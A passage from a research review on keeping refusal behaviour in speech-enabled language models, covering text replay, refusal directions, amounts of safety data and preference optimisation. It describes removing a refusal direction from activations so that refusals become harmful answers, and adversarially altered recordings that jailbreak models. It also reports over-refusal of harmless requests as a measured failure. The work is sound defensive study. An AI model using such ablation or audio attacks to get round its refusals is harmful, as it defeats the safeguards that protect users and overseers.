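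This suggests that the model could still recognise harmful requests, which it must do to refuse them selectively. It also shows that a written instruction can control how a model answers speech. However, the test contained only harmful requests, so it could not detect over-refusal of the kind the AdaShield prompt caused.

The other defence was to train on the harmless questions least similar to harmful requests. When the researchers used the quarter with the least similar wording, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 both ended at 3.27%, safer than before training. Qwen2.5-Omni still rose from 0.19% to 5.19%. Choosing speech data this way could reduce the need for safety examples in some models, but evidently not in all.

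### A shared refusal direction

Foo and Lee provide the strongest evidence that refusals of written and spoken requests have a common basis, at least in Qwen2.5-Omni. They compared the backbone with the connector, and also tested whether a direction calculated from written requests alone would affect the model's response to speech.

They calculated the lean towards refusal from the scores $z_t$ that the model gives to possible first words. With $R$ for the refusing words and $C$ for the complying ones, it is

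$$G = \log\sum_{t\in R}e^{z_t}-\log\sum_{t\in C}e^{z_t}$$

They gave the backbone written harmful and harmless requests and calculated the direction between the two groups' average activations at the sixteenth layer. Then they played the model harmful recordings and removed this direction from each activation. They rescaled each activation to its original length so that removing the direction didn't also weaken it.

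On spoken requests, removing the direction found from text lowered $G$ 99% as much as removing the one found from audio. On written requests, removing the audio direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions overlap heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.76 (an angle of about 40 degrees).

This supports text replay, because training that strengthens refusals along the text direction would probably also affect spoken requests. Refusal rates may still differ, because a spoken request may push the activations less far along the shared direction. Replay may also change how a model refuses. In text-only experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, refusals learned through supervised replay depended much less on the original refusal direction.

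All the recordings were synthetic readings of written requests, so the model may turn the speech into something like an internal transcript and then refuse that. Shared wording cannot explain the whole effect, because a direction fitted on other requests kept 75% of its effect on paraphrased recordings. An internal transcript would still help text replay, as long as the model forms one reliably from real voices.

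The first word is also an imperfect guide to the full answer. When Foo and Lee removed the direction found from audio, 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals turned into harmful answers, compared with 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5. They report the transfer between text and audio only for Qwen2.5-Omni. Repeating the transfer test on Audio Flamingo 3 would be a good check on the connector explanation, which implies the text direction should have less effect there.

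### Leaving audio out of the safety data

Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of removing audio from safety training. In *OMNIGUARD*, they trained a classifier, based on Qwen2.5-Omni, to label material safe or unsafe and explain the label, using over 210,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. In a separate experiment, they trained four versions, each without one of these input types, and tested every version on all four.

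The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 100. Each score in the middle column is the average across the three versions trained on that type of input.

| Test input | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
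| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The classifier detected unsafe audio about as well without audio safety data as with it. Its slight advantage without that data is misleading, because the 64.6 for training with audio includes the version trained without text, which did worse on a spoken version of WildGuard, a set of written safety prompts. Removing written data made the classifier worse at judging speech, which itself supports transfer from text to speech.

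Comparison with the other results in *OMNIGUARD* supports the same conclusion. On the two audio tests, Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 54.8 before safety training, and the classifier trained on all four types of input averaged 65.8. If the tests are comparable, the version trained without audio achieved nearly all of that gain, but they may not be, because the accuracy figures for audio differ considerably between the two experiments.

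The experiment shows that a model can learn what counts as harmful from other kinds of input and apply it to speech. It cannot show that the model would refuse, because a classifier only has to label a request. In *VoxSafeBench*, Gemini 3 Flash identified 78.4% of written English jailbreak prompts as unsafe when asked, but refused only 17.4% of them when it received them as requests. Transfer was also likely in Qwen2.5-Omni, because it could already understand speech and its text and audio refusal directions overlap heavily. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested what safety data can add after such a model has been adapted to speech.

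### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would take one backbone and adapt it to speech four times, with the same speech data and training settings. One version would get no safety examples, another would get written examples, a third the same examples read aloud, and the fourth half of each. Every safety set would contain the same number of harmful requests with refusals and matched harmless questions with helpful answers. Because the loss counts only the words of the answer, a written example and its spoken version would carry equal weight.

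The researchers would then test all four versions on audio alone, text alone, and audio with a written instruction, placing the harmful part in the speech in some tests and in the writing in others. They would need to measure over-refusal in each mode and check separately whether the model had understood the request. Let $A_0$ be the harmful-answer rate on spoken requests without safety examples, $A_T$ the rate with written examples and $A_S$ the rate with spoken ones. If spoken examples do reduce harmful answers, the share of their benefit that written examples also provide is

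$$\frac{A_0-A_T}{A_0-A_S}$$

A ratio near 1 would mean that written examples reduce harmful answers about as much as recordings do, which would favour text replay, while a ratio near 0 would favour recordings. The *SEA* experiments on Qwen2-Audio allow a rough estimate, using synthetic audio embeddings in place of recordings. For fully spoken requests, written examples lowered the harmful-answer rate from 7.70% to 4.82% and the embeddings lowered it to 2.24%, giving a ratio of 0.53. When only the harmful phrase was spoken, the ratio was 0.12. The ratios could be quite different during speech adaptation, because the model was trained on these examples after adaptation and the embeddings closely matched the format of the second test.

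Researchers could test whether the transfer of refusal from text to speech depends on the architecture by repeating the experiment with two connectors on the same backbone, only one of them trained to match the backbone's text vectors. If the ratio were high only with the matched connector, developers of models with matched connectors could rely mainly on written examples, while other developers would need recordings.

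## How much safety data is needed

A developer who adds refusals to speech training, written or spoken, has to decide how many to include. Papers give the amount as the number of different safety examples, as their share of the training mix, or as the number of times the model sees each one, and these are easy to confuse. Suppose a mix has $N$ safety examples, each shown $k$ times, and $M$ other examples, each shown $j$ times. The model then trains on a safety example $Nk$ times, and the share is

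$$s=\frac{Nk}{Nk+Mj}$$

If a model makes four passes through 500 safety examples and 20,000 others, it trains on a safety example 2,000 times and $s$ is 2.4%. A single pass through 2,000 safety examples and 80,000 others gives the same two figures. But the larger set contains four times as many different harmful requests, so the model has a better chance of learning what they have in common instead of memorising them.

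Speech researchers also measure data in hours of audio, which are a poor guide to how much weight the safety data has in training because the loss is computed only on the words of the answer.

### Four hours of harmful speech

The most detailed amounts for speech come from a team at Amazon that included several of the *SpeechGuard* researchers. Alexos, Peri and colleagues, in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, which they presented at the Interspeech conference in 2025, took harmful questions and refusals from four text collections. Two text-to-speech systems read the questions aloud, using between 2 and 26 voices for each. This produced 6,600 harmful examples, or four hours of audio. The team also had 160,000 spoken instructions with helpful answers, or 150 hours. The harmful examples therefore made up

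$$\frac{6{,}600}{166{,}600}\approx 4.0\%\ \text{of the examples}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4}{154}\approx 2.6\%\ \text{of the hours.}$$

The share of hours is lower because the harmful recordings were shorter, averaging 2.2 seconds compared with 3.4.

There were probably far fewer than 6,600 different questions. If there were 6,600, each recorded in at least two voices, the average recording would last about a second, which is too short for most questions. The figure more likely counts recordings, which would mean there were at most 3,300 different questions.

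The mix in the team's basic safety training also differed from the 4%. They built speech models on two versions of Flan-T5, with 800 million and 3 billion parameters, and trained them first on speech recognition and then for 200 passes on the helpful set. Plain safety tuning followed, with 100 passes through the harmful set alone, so refusals were 100% of the data in that stage. Counting repeats, training on the two sets used 660,000 harmful examples and 32 million helpful ones, so 2% of the examples were harmful.

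Plain safety tuning raised the larger model's rate of safe answers to unaltered harmful speech from 59.1% to 97.0%, and the smaller model's from 48.4% to 85.3%. Text models the team trained on the written form of the helpful set scored 97.8% for the larger model and 91.2% for the smaller. If the tests are comparable, tuning on about four hours of harmful speech brought the larger speech model nearly back to the level of its text counterpart.

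### How far to trust the 97%

The test had only 66 questions, all in synthetic speech. The score of 97.0% means 64 safe answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 90% to 99%. The interval for the score before safety tuning runs from 47% to 70%, so chance does not explain the improvement.

A language model judged the answers. When the team compared its verdicts with human labels on 100 answers, it had caught only 65% of the unsafe ones. If it missed the same proportion in the main test and never flagged a safe answer by mistake, the larger model's true harmful-answer rate would have fallen from $40.9/0.65\approx 63\%$ to $3.0/0.65\approx 4.7\%$. Both the improvement and the remaining harm would then be larger than reported. At the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, the rate after tuning would be about 16%.

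Over-refusal is a bigger concern, because Alexos and colleagues did not measure it. After 100 passes through only refusals, a model could have learned to refuse every recording, which would have scored 100% on the test. The team also scored whether answers were relevant, but that would not reveal over-refusal, since a refusal is a relevant answer to a harmful question.

The helpful set may also have contained refusals. It has 160,000 pairs, the same number as the set in *SpeechGuard*, which included safety data, and the team describes the text models trained on its written form as "fine-tuned for safety". If it did contain refusals, the models saw more than 6,600 safety examples, and the model that scored 59.1% had already had some safety training.

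### How much harmless data to mix in

The main purpose of the work was to protect models against recordings that an attacker has altered very slightly to make the model comply. Adversarial training creates such recordings during training and teaches the model to refuse them. The team alternated passes through the altered harmful recordings and the helpful set, for 100 passes in total. Here the 4% does describe the mix, and the model saw each harmful example about 50 times.

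On unaltered speech, this training raised the rate of safe answers to 100% for the larger model and 90.7% for the smaller one. The team then varied the number of helpful examples while keeping the harmful set the same. The table gives the rate of safe answers under attack.

| Helpful examples | Harmful share of the mix | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 20.9% | 25.8% | 18.2% |
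| 50,000 | 11.7% | 33.3% | 60.6% |
| 160,000 | 4.0% | 19.7% | 71.2% |

The smaller model did best with 50,000 helpful examples and the larger one with all 160,000. Alexos and colleagues suggest that the smaller model overfitted with more, and they advise choosing the amount according to model size. The evidence for the smaller model is weak, because its best and worst scores, 22 and 13 safe answers out of 66, could differ by chance. The larger model's rise from 18.2% to 60.6% is too big to be chance.

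Diluting the refusals made the larger model safer. This may be because the number of passes was fixed, so a bigger helpful set also meant more training overall, and perhaps more refusals if the set contained any. *SpeechGuard* likewise found that adding harmless speech made two of its three models safer. At least for these models, a larger share of refusals did not guarantee more safety. But the scores in the table come from deliberate attacks, so they do not show how much harmless data a model needs to handle ordinary requests.

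### How few examples suffice in text

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) is the classic experiment on varying the amount of safety data in text-model training. The researchers added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, so safety data made up between 0.5% and 9.1% of the mix. To make the safety examples, they rewrote questions from a red-teaming collection as instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe answers, most of them refusals. They then trained three early open models for up to four passes through the data.

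Without safety data, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness, as scored by a separate model, began to fall with 100 safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the training data, reduced it substantially. The safety examples did not harm the model's general ability. On BoolQ, a reading test, it scored 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples.

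Over-refusal increased with the amount of safety data. With 2,000 examples, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. This fits the later finding that matched harmless examples reduce over-refusal. They did not test more than 2,000 examples, and their result does not show that a better-designed mix should be limited to that number.

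Over-refusal may depend more on how heavily training weights the safety data than on the number of examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw heavy over-refusal in Mistral with only 500 safety examples, 9.1% of each task's data, but their loss gave those examples extra weight.

The effect of a given number of safety examples depended on whether they were phrased as questions or instructions. Models trained on safety questions ("How do I break into a house?") obeyed malicious instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") more often than those trained on safety instructions. An even mix of questions and instructions worked about as well as instructions alone.

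### Choosing which examples to add

If some safety examples are more useful than others, a developer could choose the best ones and use fewer. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, training Llama 2 7B with 20,000 Alpaca instructions for three passes. They drew between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection of 2,483.

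The researchers first used a classifier to sort the collection by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Some harmful requests had safe but cooperative answers, and some harmless requests had needless refusals. In trials that each used 50 examples of one type, refusals of harmful requests made the model safest. The researchers then labelled the examples by category of harm and drew equally from each category, so that a small sample would not be mostly about one kind of harm, such as theft.

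The table compares random selection with this balanced selection of refusals. The rates are for the modified requests in SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, which are meant to get past a model's refusals. Without safety data, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Share of the mix | Harmful answers, random selection | Harmful answers, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.73% | 46.94% |
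| 100 | 0.50% | 38.67% | 31.42% |
| 150 | 0.74% | 27.39% | 20.39% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.36% | 11.87% |
| 350 | 1.7% | 10.54% | 9.82% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.70% | 7.79% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.12% | 6.25% |

The first 250 randomly chosen examples lowered the rate by about 44 points, and the next 750 lowered it by only 7. Careful selection helped most with small sets. Interpolating between the nearest set sizes tested, 150 selected examples worked about as well as 200 random ones would have. At 1,000 examples, the difference between selected and random sets was within the margin of error. Over-refusal on XSTest rose with the number of examples even when all of them were refusals of harmful requests.

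The abstract reports a 41% drop in harmfulness with 0.05% additional data, but the 0.05% figure appears to have a misplaced decimal point. The matching result, from another selection method, used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

A comparison between two versions of Llama 3 is closer to the situation in speech adaptation. With 50 random safety examples, the version without instruction training scored 2.09 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, and the version that already had instruction and safety training scored 1.28. With 100 examples, the scores were 1.80 and 0.83. A backbone that already refuses harmful requests may therefore need fewer examples to keep refusing than another backbone needs to learn to refuse. However, Pham and colleagues do not report scores for these models without added safety data, so the gap could reflect a difference that existed before the examples were added.

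The answers in the safety data matter as well as the requests. Kim and Kim reduced false refusals by training only on the reasons for refusing, and the reduction held at all four sizes they tried, from 256 to 2,048 safety examples.

*SafeMol* (2026) reports a similar levelling-off in a model that takes molecular structures as input, with harmful answers falling little beyond around 2,000 safety examples. As the number of examples grew, the model refused fewer harmless questions about hazardous molecules but more requests for safe experimental procedures. A single over-refusal score could have hidden this change. The 2,000 examples equalled only 0.14% of the original model's training data. Researchers working on text models needed a similar number of examples to get most of the benefit, but a far larger share of the training data, which suggests that the number is the better guide when safety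 training comes after the main training.

### The amounts used in speech

The table compares the speech experiments. "Share" is the proportion of harmful requests in the training stage where the model learned to refuse. The harmful-answer rates are for unaltered requests and are given before and after training where both are known.

| Experiment | Safety data | Hours | Share | Passes | Harmful-answer rate | Over-refusal |
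|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SpeechGuard*, Mistral | part of 160,000 pairs | part of 150 | not given | not given | 18.6% after | not measured |
| Alexos and colleagues, plain tuning, larger model | 6,600 harmful | 4 | 100% | 100 | 40.9% → 3.0% | not measured |
| Same model, adversarial training | 6,600 harmful, 160,000 helpful | 4 harmful, 150 helpful | 4% | about 50 | 40.9% → 0% | not measured |
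| Yang and colleagues, full answers, Qwen2-Audio | 1,400 harmful and harmless | not given | not given | 10 | 6.17% → 19.83% | 1.31% → 0.74% |
| Same model, matched first word | 700 harmful, 700 harmless | not given | 50% | 10 | 6.17% → 1.31% | 1.31% → 10.11% |
| Same model, adjusted vectors | 700 harmful, 700 harmless | not given | 50% | 10 | 6.17% → 2.40% | 1.31% → 2.06% |
| Lin and colleagues, steering, Qwen2-Audio | 100 harmful, 100 harmless | not given | 50% | no training | 51.6% → 10.8% | measured |

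The rates cannot be used to rank the methods because the tests and judges differ. But three of the rows are for the same model after ten passes through 1,400 spoken questions, and its harmful-answer rate ranged from 1.31% to 19.83%. The choice of questions and training targets clearly made a large difference with this amount of data. Yang and colleagues penalised changes to the model's weights in every run, so ten passes may have had less effect than they would in ordinary fine-tuning.

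The two Amazon teams used the most data but did not measure over-refusal. Researchers had few ready-made tests for it at the time, and *AOR-Bench* notes that evaluations relied on text benchmarks converted to speech. Still, a team with a text-to-speech system could have converted the harmless prompts in XSTest.

### A workable range

For ordinary harmful requests, the evidence supports starting with several hundred to a few thousand safety examples. In text, 500 to 1,000 safety examples in a mix of about 20,000 give most of the benefit. In speech, training on 700 harmful questions with suitable target responses, or on 6,600 recordings with ordinary refusals, was enough to achieve low harmful-answer rates. The experiments with synthetic audio embeddings used 2,000 harmful examples. Since over-refusal can rise while harmful answers barely fall, a developer should add data in steps and measure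 both rates each time.

This range is only a rough guide, because a search found no published study that varies the amount of spoken safety data while holding everything else fixed. Alexos and colleagues varied the harmless data, and the other teams each used a single amount. Researchers could train copies of one speech model on 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 spoken refusals, keeping the harmless speech, the number of passes and the voices the same. A second set of runs could keep the total at 10,000 training examples of refusals but vary how many are distinct, from 100 repeated 100 times to 10,000 used once. That would show whether developers need more distinct requests or more repetition.

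The amount of safety data needed matters most for large models. Phi-4-Multimodal's second stage of speech training used about 100 million examples. In text, a mix with 2.4% safety data worked well. Matching that share here would take about 2.5 million safety examples, so a developer with 6,600 would have to repeat each one more than 370 times. A short safety stage after speech adaptation avoids this repetition because a few thousand examples can make up a large part of its training mix, even with harmless speech included.

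## What preference optimisation adds

Text replay and spoken safety data usually rely on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers it should give. These never include harmful answers, so the training has little direct effect on what the model does once it has begun a harmful answer. Preference optimisation also uses examples of answers the model should avoid. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers normally apply it after supervised fine-tuning.

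### The loss for a pair of answers

Each training example has a prompt $x$, here a recording and any written instruction, with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a dispreferred answer $y^-$. DPO compares the model in training, $p_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before DPO began, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

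where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to the frozen copy. Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since DPO started.

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the prompt is a spoken request for help with fraud. After some training, the refusal has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as likely as before. The harmful answer has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about a twentieth as likely as before. The margin is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)\approx0.47$. The loss was 0.69 at the start, when both log-ratios were zero.

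The formula comes from reinforcement learning. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on people's choices between answers, then trained the language model to earn a high reward $r$ without moving too far from the original. The ideal model would give each answer a probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. This term cancels when DPO subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

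Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The step gets smaller as the model separates the two answers better. Its weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and about 0.02 at a margin of 4.

However, the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5, even though the refusal is now less likely than before training. DPO can therefore make both answers less likely, and the model may then give a response that matches neither.

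### Spoken pairs in both directions

A developer can build pairs from a harmful question and its matched harmless question, with the same synthetic voice reading both.

| Recording | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| "How can I forge a doctor's prescription?" | a refusal | instructions for forging one |
| "How can I renew a doctor's prescription?" | steps for renewing one | a refusal |

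The renewal pair keeps the model from simply refusing every recording. Suppose that the model ignored the difference between "forge" and "renew", and training raised the margin in favour of refusing by $k$ on both questions. The total loss would be

$$\log(1+e^{-k})+\log(1+e^{k})$$

which is lowest at $k=0$. The model can make progress only by responding differently to the two words. Supervised fine-tuning on matched questions also encourages this, but it never explicitly marks the refusal of the harmless question as wrong.

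Both the good and the bad answers can come from the model itself. The developer samples several answers to each recording and has a judge pick one of each. If the model never refuses the harmful question, a system prompt can get it to refuse. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared these self-generated refusals with human-written ones as the preferred answers for its language model, and chose the self-generated ones.

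Mistral's team used a similar process to improve the general quality of answers from its speech model *Voxtral* (2025). The team sampled pairs of answers from the model during training, replaced the audio with a transcript, and had a text reward model rank the answers. This "online" DPO improved answers more than DPO on a fixed set of pairs. For safety data, a transcript also helps the judge avoid rewarding answers that are safe only because the model misheard the request.

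Preference optimisation needs more care for models that reply in speech. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people's preferences between spoken answers matched preferences between the same answers in text at only about the level of chance. Judgments of whether an answer contains instructions for forgery should depend less on the format, but a refusal that reads well may sound long-winded or cold.

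### Answers from the model or from other models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that using a stronger model to write the preferred answers can make safety much worse. They first gave six text models of seven or eight billion parameters supervised training on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then ran DPO on answers to the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the answers came from. The table gives the share of 100 AdvBench requests for which GPT-4o gave the model's answer its highest harmfulness score.

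| Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| model's own best | model's own worst | 16% | 14.3% |
| best from eleven models | worst from the same eleven | 30% | 22.2% |
| best from six models | worst from the same six | 26% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o's answer | model's own | 56% | 53.8% |
| human-chosen answer from the dataset | model's own | 64% | 56.5% |

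The model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. The source of the answers made almost no difference to scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to prefer GPT-4o's style without learning what made an answer safe. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from a model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs fell close to zero within a few steps. But the researchers could not identify the cue the models used. The harmful-answer rate was between 49% and 60% when they matched the lengths of the human-chosen answers and the model's own, cleaned up the formatting or matched relevance, compared with 51% before.

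Another difference may explain much of the gap. When GPT-4o or a person supplied the preferred answer, the model's own answer was always treated as the rejected one, even if it was a good refusal. This may have happened often, because the models had already had safety training. In the other rows of the table, a reward model chose both answers. The fairer comparison is therefore between a model's own answers and the mixed pools, which averaged 14.3% and 22–28% respectively. Self-generated answers still have a meaningful advantage, but it is much smaller than 16% against 56%.

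The choice of pairs can matter more than their number. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with DPO on 1,000 high-quality pairs gave harmful answers 24.0% of the time under attacks that suppress refusals. With 5,000 pairs from the full dataset, the rate was 25.0%.

### DPO in speech models

The survey *WavChat* (2024) described preference optimisation for spoken dialogue models as "virtually absent". Several developers have used it since, mostly for purposes other than refusals.

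Qwen2-Audio's training ended with DPO, using prompts that included audio and answers that people had labelled as good or bad (Chu, Xu and colleagues, *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, 2024). DPO was meant to make the model more factual and better at following desired behaviour. The published tests cover speech recognition, translation, emotion, other sounds and audio chat, but they include no refusal score and no comparison before and after DPO. Other teams later applied DPO to the same model to reduce hallucination. In *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the dispreferred answers to multiple-choice questions were wrong options chosen at random.

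*Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a model with 130 billion parameters that answers with alternating blocks of text and audio tokens. When its developers applied DPO to both, the speech stopped matching the text in some answers. They suspected that DPO had damaged the model's ability to generate speech, so they left the audio tokens out of the loss. For an answer $y$, the log-ratio then becomes

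$$\sum_{t:\,y_t\text{ is text}}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

This would suit refusals, because the text tokens determine what the model says and the audio tokens only voice it. But the evaluation had no safety category. The developers also averaged the weights of three models, giving the DPO version a weight of 1/11 and two supervised versions 5/11 each. DPO had started from one of those supervised versions, so the final model kept only an eleventh of the change DPO made to the weights, and even a strong effect on refusals might have been lost.

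Phi-4-Multimodal's audio safety training followed Microsoft's text recipe, which used preference data, but Microsoft did not report what that data contributed. DPO for general quality does not guarantee refusals. Voxtral was trained this way and still had a low refusal rate in Foo and Lee's tests.

### A comparison using synthetic audio

*SEA* provides the closest test of DPO against supervised fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio on written safety data or on synthetic audio embeddings, using each method separately instead of running DPO after supervised training. The table shows their DPO results alongside the supervised result for embeddings. The first four columns give harmful-answer rates, and the last gives a speech-chat score, which was 5.47 for the original model.

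| Training | All written | All spoken | Harmful phrase spoken | The same, after noise | Speech chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, DPO | 6.58% | 4.85% | 18.87% | 35.56% | 5.58 |
| Embeddings, supervised | 3.31% | 2.24% | 1.73% | 1.77% | 4.87 |
| Embeddings, DPO | 7.71% | 4.61% | 3.16% | 4.15% | 5.57 |

With embeddings, supervised fine-tuning produced a safer model than DPO in every input mode, but DPO preserved the model's general ability. Supervised fine-tuning was also safer for the image and video models that Lu and colleagues trained on synthetic embeddings. They credit the reference model in the DPO loss with preserving general ability, and recommend DPO for that reason. A developer most concerned about harmful answers could reasonably choose the supervised version.

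Models trained on preference pairs still needed audio data. After DPO on text, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 35.56% of requests in which noise came before a spoken harmful phrase, slightly more than before training.

The comparison may underrate DPO, because the pairs came from a public dataset of other models' answers instead of Qwen2-Audio's own. It also does not measure over-refusal, where DPO should help most if some pairs favour refusing harmful requests and others favour answering harmless ones. A search for work up to December 2026 found no study that isolates the effect of DPO on refusals of actual recordings. For over-refusal, the best evidence comes from text.

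### Fewer false refusals, but worse answers

In a study of Hausa, a West African language, DPO seems to have corrected over-refusal without any loss of safety. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first on safe answers and then on preference pairs. One version used 3,000 translated examples corrected by people, and another added 7,000 uncorrected machine translations. Google's Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and measures the language of answers to harmful prompts.

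| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 9.6% | 0.021 |
| supervised, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.238 |
| the same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.023 |
| supervised, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.350 |
| the same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.036 |

DPO cut false refusals from 40.5% to 11.0%, close to the original model's 9.6%. Quality also fell back to about its original level. Asked in Hausa how to steal candles from a shop, the original and DPO models both rambled about the shop, while the supervised model refused fluently. The judge counted such harmless nonsense as safe, so the 100% refusal rate is weak evidence of how often the model actually refused. On a harmless question about a food, both the original and DPO models switched to Chinese.

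Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model when to refuse but made it less fluent. The results could be explained at least as well by DPO undoing most of what supervised training had taught. The preference pairs came from a safety dataset and included no separate set of harmless questions where a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal, so it is unclear how they would have taught the model to answer more harmless questions. The larger dataset's uncorrected pairs often contained two safe answers, which gave DPO even less to learn from.

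The published rates are also inconsistent. The judge was supposed to label each answer to a harmless prompt helpful, partly helpful or refused, and the helpfulness score gave half credit for partly helpful answers. If DPO left only 11.0% refused, the score should be at least 44.5%, but the reported score is 25.5%. Either many answers went unlabelled or one of the rates was not calculated as described, so the drop to 11.0% is weak evidence that DPO fixes over-refusal.

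### A perfect training score and no refusals

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* that they tried DPO three times on two generations of a small Brazilian Portuguese model, and it never stopped the model from complying with harmful requests.

The first attempt at preference optimisation used pairs from an existing dataset, and the last used about 28,400 pairs made by others. The most informative attempt came between these and used answers from the model itself, with $\beta=0.1$. After 153 training steps, the model ranked the preferred answer above the other in nearly every training pair, with an average margin of 1.03. Yet it refused none of 16 harmful requests it had not seen in training.

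The DPO loss shows how this can happen. The team reports an average of +0.85 for the preferred answers after multiplying by $\beta$, which corresponds to a log-ratio of 8.5, so the refusals had typically become about 4,900 times as likely as before. But a refusal that started with a probability of one in a trillion would still come up only about five times in a billion. The log-ratio for the harmful answers was about −1.8, spread over all their words, so the probability of the first word may have hardly changed. Once the model chose a first word such as "Sure", it was likely to comply.

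Supervised fine-tuning then succeeded when Menezes and colleagues trained the second-generation model on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to sensitive or harmless requests, and 1,700 general examples. The model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, up from 1–3%, and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. An earlier mix with about 11% general data had led to refusals of 50% of harmless requests on a smaller test. Raising the general share to nearly half, and later adding more helpful examples, lowered that rate to 11.8% without DPO.

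Before DPO, the Hausa model had learned to refuse fluently but did so too often, while the Manacá model almost never refused. DPO therefore had to make a very unlikely answer common in the Manacá model, with a small learning rate and few steps. DPO is better suited to changing how often a model gives answers it already produces, so a speech model that has lost its refusals will probably need supervised examples first.

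### Following supervised training with DPO

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) give more convincing support for that order in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They trained several text models on refusals, harmless answers and general instructions in many languages, then ran DPO on pairs sampled from each fine-tuned model. They made harmless prompts by replacing the harmful words in a request with innocent ones. Each cell gives the rate in the original model, after supervised training, and after DPO.

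| Model | Harmful requests answered | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.5% → 2.3% → 0.5% | 12.5% → 14.2% → 8.0% | 82.6% → 27.4% → 34.6% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.7% → 2.1% → 0.5% | 29.6% → 13.8% → 6.0% | 83.2% → 45.6% → 38.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 15.1% → 1.5% → 0.8% | 3.1% → 20.2% → 13.7% | 52.5% → 26.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% → 0.7% → 0.8% | 7.4% → 6.8% → 2.6% | 4.6% → 35.7% → 24.8% |

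Supervised training brought most of the reduction in harmful answers. DPO kept those rates low and reduced refusals of matched harmless prompts by between 4 and 8 points in all four models. But on OR-Bench, whose prompts were less like the training data, DPO increased refusals in two of the models. Some of those refusals were correct, since Neuwinger and colleagues judged about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts to be harmful. Some of their own harmless prompts may be harmful too, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked. The study did not compare DPO with an equal amount of further supervised training, which might have produced some of the same gains.

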